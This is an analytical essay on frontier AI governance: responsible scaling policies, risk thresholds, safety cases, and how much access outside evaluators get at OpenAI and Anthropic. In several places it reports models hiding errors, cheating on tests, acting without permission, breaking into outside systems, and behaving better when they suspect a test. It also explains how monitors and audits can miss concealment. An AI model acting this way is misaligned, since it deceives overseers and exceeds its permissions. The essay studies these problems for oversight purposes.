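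Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, as with the biology tests, so reaching one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety. And one company alone might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards for more capable models. The company cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers was not currently possible. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

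Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, and it has not yet matched them. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

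Critics objected most to the broken promise. In April 2026 the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was giving up firm barriers to release and would rely on arguments that Anthropic itself found reasonable. In a second post, thezvi said that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and described the new policy as a plan that rests on trust.

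Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, replied in advance to part of this complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, trace how the warning broadened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it applied if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, but they came to think it was better for the company to admit the limits of a promise than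 to leave in place one it would not honour. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own rules in response, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

They also report an argument for the change that bears on the dispute between Rudner and Jeffrey. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had passed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Separating the report of a risk from the response to it should reduce that incentive. Jeffrey wanted roughly this separation, but he assumed that the scientist would hand the probability to somebody else, and Anthropic still handles both steps itself.

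Anthropic has replaced some of its old requirements with public goals that it does not regard as binding. In February 2026 it gave itself until January 2027 to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of the outside hackers it rewards for reporting them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, based on a comparison of an automated system with the hackers' results. A goal with a date and a comparison is easier to check than a vague duty, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

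Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic could evidently still pause after dropping the pledge, though Williams and Freund had doubted that it would pause even while the pledge was in force. But the end of the pause also depends on Anthropic's judgement. If it paused because it believed it was ahead of its competitors, its policy lets it resume when it no longer believes so. If the pause was voluntary, the company can resume whenever it chooses.

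### Asking people outside the companies

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who, besides the company, should help set the acceptable level of risk. Between September and October 2024, they invited 379 people, most of them from a network that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. All the questions were optional, and only about 116 people finished.

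They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They thought companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Most also agreed that a company should say publicly when it passes one.

The experts surveyed did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. The questionnaire offered several possible grounds, including cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, the standards of other industries and people's preferences. The experts also did not agree on what a company should do after passing a threshold, beyond telling people. They therefore shared views about procedure but not about how much risk is too much, which is to be expected if that question is largely one of value.

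Schuett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their survey. They did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questions may have implied that they were. The answers also date from 2024, before the incidents and releases that have since shown how thresholds work in practice. A panel of experts has no more right than a laboratory to decide for everyone else what risk to run, even if its members have less to gain.

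Schuett and colleagues also held a public consultation to gather views that the experts might have missed. An open consultation is good for finding arguments but is a poor guide to what the public wants, because people who respond to a request for comments on AI thresholds are unlikely to resemble those who don't.

An opinion poll with a representative sample would avoid that problem. It could show whether people trust AI companies to test their own models or would prefer independent testing. It would be less useful for setting a limit on risk, because most respondents have had no reason to think about the difference between a 0.1% and a 0.01% chance of disaster, and their answers may depend on whether the question mentions the benefits or the deaths first. Pollsters might learn more by asking about concrete trades, such as how many months people would wait for a better medical assistant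 in return for halving the chance of an attack on hospitals.

A citizens' assembly gives people time to consider such trades. Organisers choose members of the public by lot, usually to reflect the wider population. The members hear from specialists and discuss the question before making recommendations. An assembly could decide how to value the losses in the release rule and whether harm to people who gain nothing from a model should count for more. Specialists would then work out which tests and safeguards fit its answer.

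An assembly's members would still depend on experts to brief them, and many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies. The assembly would therefore need critics of the companies among its witnesses, and enough time for members to question both sides. It would also need someone to act on its conclusions. A developer could voluntarily adopt the assembly's limit but later abandon it, as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause.

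## System cards, risk reports and safety cases

A limit on risk is of little use unless outsiders can find out whether a company's models stay within it. Mostly they have to rely on documents the company writes about itself.

OpenAI's leaders base their release decisions on internal reports, while the public gets a shorter account in the system card. OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its tests, the results for each danger it tracks and its reasons for release, but it may redact or summarise to protect safety or its intellectual property. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, warns that readers may see the outcome but not all the steps that led the company to it. A reader who objects to a release then cannot tell which step she disagrees with.

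The table compares system cards, Anthropic's risk reports and safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting.

| | System card | Risk report | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What one model can do, and why the company released it | That the benefits of the company's models justify their risks | That one system is safe enough in its setting |
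| Evidence | Selected test results and a description of safeguards | Threats, tests and safeguards across several models | Whatever each step of the argument needs |
| Author | The developer | The developer's experts, with executives' approval | The developer, ideally with a separate reviewer |
| Timing | Usually at launch, after the decision | Every three to six months | Before the decision, with later updates |
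| What a reader can challenge | The published results and the company's reading of them | The step from the evidence to a level of risk | Every step, if she is allowed to see it |

System cards rely heavily on other documents. Anthropic says its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, explains the reasoning for the release under its Responsible Scaling Policy. A reader who wants to test that reasoning also needs the policy and the risk reports. Readers can still use cards for some useful checks, such as comparing OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6 Sol for AI self-improvement with METR's separate assessment.

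The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra has no system card. Much of what the public knows about its faults therefore comes from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal. According to extracts in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Jain said the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes pressed ahead without asking permission.

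Anthropic's risk reports come closer to an argument. According to Samadi, the policy calls for each report to describe how the models could cause a catastrophe, the results of tests of their capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place. The report must then assess each threat and the overall risk, and weigh the risks against the benefits. Many headings in the August 2026 report, which also covers automated AI research, state conclusions, so a reader can find a claim about misalignment and check the evidence that follows it. But because each report covers several models together, it is less useful for judging whether Anthropic should have released a particular one.

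### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) identifies four parts of a safety case. The objective states what counts as safe enough. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that, if all true, establish it. The evidence supports those claims, and the scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer must start by assuming the system is unsafe and show otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be "defensible", so critics need a chance to attack it.

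By this definition a list of tests is not a safety case, and neither is proof that a company followed its safety framework. The company would also have to argue that following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, for example by justifying where it set the thresholds.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case for a hypothetical model that anyone with a free account can use. They define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of at least one in ten million that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The case includes a margin for later improvements, such as a year of better tools and prompts, and the developer must write a new case once improvements use up that margin. No capability test can measure a probability of one in ten million, so the developer has to infer the risk indirectly, from evidence such as the model's failure at certain tasks.

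*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, it might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Inability is the simplest to argue, but developers can no longer make that argument once models are capable enough. After OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, for instance, its case for release had to rest on safeguards and the model's behaviour.

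Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a doubt that would make an argument fail. Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false. Others show that the evidence does not support a claim, even though the claim may still be true. Sol's cheating was a defeater of this second kind when METR tried to measure its time horizon.

### An example: help for a novice

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. It must first define "materially". In this invented example, the developer gives novices harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the difficult parts of the real work. It counts the help as material if access to the model raises their success rate more than five percentage points above that of novices with only a search engine. The top claim is that the released model will give no material help before the next review, in six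 months. The argument needs four subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks resemble the hard parts of the real work | Biologists' comparison of the two | The tasks omit the step where the model helps most | Cleared biologists could review the tasks in confidence |
| The model raises success by no more than five points | A randomised trial | The trial was too small, or the novices already had useful skills | A statistician could recheck anonymised data, and another laboratory could repeat the trial |
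| The trial drew out all the help the model can give | Attempts by experts, using a version that does not refuse | The testers used the model badly, or it hid its ability | Evaluators with the same version could try to get more from it |
| Nobody will have a more capable version before the review | Security records and a list of planned upgrades | A thief retrains the model, or the developer adds a powerful tool | Anyone could retest the public version, but only someone with inside access could check the security |

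No experiment could show that the five-point limit is right or wrong, so the table contains no evidence for it. A reader can only object that the limit exposes people to too much risk or blocks too much useful work.

The trial is easy to misread. Suppose eight of 100 novices with the model complete the tasks, against five of 100 without it. The three-point difference is within the developer's five-point limit for material help. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +10 points, so the true difference could be about twice the limit. At the same success rates, each group would need about 1,160 people for the interval to exclude differences above five points. The developer could truthfully report that the trial found no statistically significant difference, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model gives no material help.

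A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of the four subclaims can be at most 95% sure that all four are true, and may be only 80% sure, because four doubts of 5% can add up to 20%. Doubts of this size would make a figure such as one in ten million hard to defend, even though a failed argument would not mean that the model was dangerous.

Writing the argument out lets people dispute specific parts of it, though it does not remove these weaknesses. A virologist who thinks the tasks omit an important step can say so without having an opinion on the statistics. If a system card reported only that the risk was low, she would have to guess what the company had assumed.

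### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI now wants safety cases before it trains a model as well as before it releases one. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The company wrote that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run at the frontier. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

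The guidelines cover three technical areas, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- To keep the model from learning bad habits, staff review the training data and fix tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They also track whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.
- To contain it, they put several layers of security around the systems where it runs, attack those layers themselves to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter.
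- To monitor it, they set deadlines for answering urgent alerts. If nobody responds in time, the training run pauses automatically.

Another team member then writes a dissent report, for which they look for flaws in the safety case and estimate the risk separately. The training team must respond to this report. The senior reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. If staff later find a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a procedure to pause every run it affects.

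The individual vetoes improve on a process in which an advisory group could only make recommendations. They at least partly answer Rosenbacke and colleagues' question about who can say no, because they give that power to the holders of particular positions. Thezvi would extend it to the board and technical staff so that it is not held by only one level of management.

The same post expresses doubt that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Buhl and colleagues' definition supports this doubt, because the guidelines mostly describe good practices, and a team that followed them all would still have to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. The account on Wallstreetcn names internal oversight bodies and auditors as readers of the safety case. The public is to receive the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

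By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It said the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear when the group must take part.

The dissent report depends on people who feel free to write it. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant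 breach of trust’*. An outsider cannot settle that dispute, but even if OpenAI is right, a dissenter who shares that fear may write a milder report.

### What happened in older industries

Safety cases spread because earlier methods had failed. Regulators used to give companies rules for designing their equipment. Buhl and colleagues recount that, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of whole systems. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a British public inquiry recommended that offshore operators write safety cases.

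The best-known failure of the safety case method involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

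Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer how much work was unfinished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to read BAE's reports but still supported the sign-off. The Nimrod had a safety case, a customer who accepted it and an adviser who endorsed it, so someone checking only that these existed would have found nothing wrong.

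Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. She would rather have engineers start with the harm a system could do and search for ways it might happen.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod had a bad one, and that no method can work if the adviser does not read the reports. Haddon-Cave himself proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on safety cases for computer systems, want authors to search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. OpenAI's dissent report is a similar remedy.

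The defenders are right that a safety case can include a serious search for flaws. But QinetiQ was supposed to provide an independent check and did not, so creating such a role does not ensure that anyone performs it. A critic also needs time, access to the evidence and some power to delay the project. An AI company under pressure to launch before a rival has reasons to limit all three.

It is uncertain whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective and they are a recognised best practice in Britain. Practitioners' approval is some evidence, since they see dangers that never reach an accident report, but many make their living from the method. Comparing accident rates doesn't answer the question, because serious accidents are rare and an industry that adopts safety cases often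 changes its rules and equipment as well.

Researchers could test whether the safety case format helps reviewers find mistakes. They could plant known flaws in some evidence, present it to some reviewers as a safety case and to others as an ordinary report, and count the flaws each group found. This would be easier than studying whether safety cases prevent disasters, though a positive result would not show that they do.

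### What a good argument can leave out

A safety case can have valid reasoning and accurate evidence but omit a fact that would overturn its conclusion, sometimes because its author does not know that fact. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that it found when employees used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. A careful safety case based on the old tests would have omitted those failures, and no reviewer could have found them by checking its logic. Companies could reduce such gaps by listing the ways people might misuse a model, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not do this systematically.

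In other cases, somebody in the company knows about the problem. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, two employees emailed executives with concerns about how the company was monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives ignored them, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. A public document that described the monitoring system accurately could still mislead readers if it omitted such a warning.

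David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches. After he resigned, he wrote in the Atlantic that the company was not taking the care he believed necessary, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Readers of the 12 reports would have had good reason to want Robinson's opinion at the time, though it does not show that any of the reports was wrong.

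Selecting among accurate results can mislead readers just as badly. Suppose an unsafe model has an even chance of passing a certain test. If the developer runs the test once and publishes the result whatever it is, readers will see a pass half the time. If it runs five independent versions and publishes only the best result, they will see a pass about 97% of the time. Readers can't tell from the published result which procedure the developer used. A developer could reduce suspicion of selective reporting by committing in advance to a list of tests and later accounting for every one, even if it had to keep some details secret.

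Readers of a redacted document cannot know how much the missing evidence matters. In November 2026, OpenAI arranged for outside assessors to complement its safety cases. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask one of them, Apollo Research, to remove confidential evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

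## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and test

Apollo can warn readers about gaps in its published evidence only if its staff have seen that evidence. What an outside evaluator can find depends heavily on what the company shows it. In 2025 and 2026, access ranged from products anyone can use to laptops and office space inside the company.

### From the public product to private interviews

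OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it and Anthropic had each run their own safety tests on the other's released models that summer. Tests of a released model can show that it does something dangerous, and other people can repeat them. But they can't show that the model would be safe without its safeguards, and they start only after the public has access to it.

Evaluators therefore ask for unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that when Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, it compared the model with pre-release checkpoints (versions saved during development). The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR their most capable internal models and the raw reasoning those models wrote as they worked. That reasoning can help an evaluator tell whether a model was unable to do a task or chose not to. If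 the company also supplies a version that never refuses, the evaluator can look for abilities that the safeguards hide. Finding none makes such abilities less likely but doesn't rule them out.

An evaluator who has only the finished model can't tell why it behaves well. A model that accepts being switched off in every test might still resist in other circumstances if the company had trained it to pass that kind of test. John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade Research, has argued that outsiders need deep access to find this out, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Training records can also reveal conduct that tests of the finished model would miss. OpenAI found that during training its model Sol had begun leaving notes telling its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers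 to assess AI safety*.

Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to check claims about loss of control. Apollo is an outside evaluator itself, so it has an interest in saying this, but the shutdown example supports its argument.

Confidential documents let an evaluator check a company's reasoning. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that the section cited a survey about use of the model whose sample size and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. A reviewer can find such a flaw without testing a model, but can't tell from a document whether staff do what it describes.

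Internal messages and decision records give an evaluator a closer view of what staff do. Two OpenAI employees had emailed executives a warning about monitoring, which an evaluator with access to that correspondence might have found. Messages don't reveal concerns that nobody wrote down, which is one reason evaluators want to interview employees in private. METR proposed in October that developers allow such interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. An employee may be mistaken or know only part of a project, so interviews are often most useful for learning which records to request.

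### What an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a way to describe how much confidence an outside evaluation deserves. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information".

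Audits in this sense cover the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A company's best-known product may behave well while employees use a riskier model with wider permissions. Engineers may loosen a filter a week after the audit. Thieves may be able to copy the model from a poorly guarded internal system and run it without safeguards, even if the public product is well defended.

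The paper describes four levels of assurance.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
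| Moderate | At least several months | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
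| Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

In a limited audit, the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. In a moderate audit, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read its decision records and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. They could catch a company that ran a test five times and published only the best result, but they would still assume that it was not actively deceiving them. Auditors try to rule out deception only at the two highest levels, partly by checking how the company has used its computing power to see whether it has trained a model in secret.

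Brundage and colleagues recommended limited audits as a minimum for frontier AI and moderate audits as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought moderate audits would be feasible by the middle of the year, and that high assurance might be feasible by early 2027 if large investments began soon. Their cost figures are loose estimates, and their descriptions of what each level detects are expert judgements, not measured success rates. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain business from more auditing.

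Auditors with this much access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. The paper suggests having them work on monitored company devices or on the premises. It also proposes secure test environments where the company cannot see the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train its next model to answer them.

### A three-week trial at OpenAI

In embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work inside the company with some of the access its employees have. METR tried something close to this at Anthropic, where a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring AI agents and published the results in March 2026.

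Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, the news outlet CNA reported. They used company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

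OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators had agreed to these terms and said the pilot was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

The terms suited an exercise meant to help OpenAI find and fix faults. They were much less useful to outsiders deciding whether to trust its monitoring, because readers could not tell how much OpenAI had taken out. The results also went out of date quickly, because the researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

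### Anthropic's three tiers

In a September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

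Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. According to CNA, it is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public.
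- METR, alone in the third tier, has access similar to an employee's and publication rights similar to those of the second.

Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified without revealing the redacted content. CNA's report on the announcement gives no end date for the arrangement.

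These publication terms are much better for readers than those of the July trial at OpenAI. If METR objects to a redaction, readers will know to be more cautious about the conclusions that the redaction affects. The terms also come close to what Anthropic pledged in September, but so far they apply to only one evaluator.

The exception for architecture could keep evaluators from finding some risks. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and laboratories told Reuters that information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a model's architecture can affect how much of its reasoning it writes out in words, and therefore how much a monitor can read.

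Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get teams of examiners and rotating staff, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. He is right that METR can't rule out problems in records it never reaches. But a small team can examine one question in depth, as METR did in its November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. A bigger difference is that bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

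On Brundage and colleagues' scale, METR's access at Anthropic seems closest to moderate assurance. High assurance would require full access to every model, including its architecture, and the authority to examine any system or decision.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) had described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that support claims about their capabilities and safeguards. The new agreements also cover how OpenAI trains models and uses them internally. According to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión*, companies used to call in evaluators shortly before a launch, too late to catch bad behaviour during training.

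The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, as thezvi and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* report them.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour |
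| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures its own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, samples of the model's work in training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's alignment tests miss and how to improve them | The tests OpenAI uses in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour |

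All four can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring again. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but METR might find nothing wrong with it even if a smaller run produced a dangerous model.

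The terms of Apollo's agreement are the best known. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. Press accounts don't include the length of the other three agreements. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. It will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three.

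Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because it would look bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, its researchers have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

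Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings. But if an engineer mentioned that a training run had rewarded a model for hiding mistakes, and OpenAI withheld the relevant records, Apollo could not publish the engineer's account. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and explain how that limited its conclusions. Employees who would speak only in confidence may never approach Apollo, especially if they share the fear that the dismissed researchers described.

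### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics compared these terms with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She added that none of them could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak is in dispute with OpenAI, but thezvi also concluded that the agreements fell short of the promise, despite welcoming them and the choice of assessors.

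OpenAI had denied in October abandoning its commitment to outside evaluators. When OpenAI announced the agreements, Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, replied that assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not already on the list and could seek official statements about things they had learned informally.

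The critics are right about the promise, because it would be unusual for an employee to need approval to discuss work with most colleagues and be unable to read their messages. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced much freer contact between its staff and METR, so the lack of a standard does not explain OpenAI's restrictions.

The company also said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September. In the accord, it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, a less demanding commitment than Altman's.

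OpenAI has a better case on technical depth. Training data, checkpoints and monitoring records are the kind of material Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to see at moderate assurance. But they also expect the auditor to read records of the company's decisions and interview staff from several departments. The four agreements could therefore produce good evidence about particular models, but much less about how OpenAI's leaders decide what to do with them.

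### What tests cannot settle

More access would not solve every problem, because a test shows only what a model did under particular conditions. The result depends partly on the harness, the set of tools, memory and controls around the model. A model that fails a task with one harness may succeed with another. OpenAI recommends that test reports state what claim the evaluators meant their setup to support. Otherwise a reader may take a failed attempt as proof that the model can't do the task.

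Rare behaviour is even harder to rule out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model behaves well in 300 independent tests. If it misbehaved 1% of the time, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all, so the tests are fairly strong evidence that the rate is lower. But a model that misbehaved 0.1% of the time would have about a 74% chance of passing, and it would misbehave about 1,000 times over a million tasks.

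This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. OpenAI and Apollo studied "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained the models o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against such conduct before acting. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

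The models often remarked in their written reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed those remarks and rarer when they added them, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better when they thought someone was checking. Those models are now old, but newer ones may be better at recognising tests. One remedy, which Apollo plans to use at OpenAI, is to examine records of ordinary internal use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Such records can still miss misconduct that the model has not yet had an opportunity to commit.

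Tests also stop being informative once models score close to the maximum. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench showed that it could complete every task in the benchmark, but not how much more it could do. Evaluators then need harder tests, and they may not finish building them before a more capable model arrives, as Anthropic found with biology.

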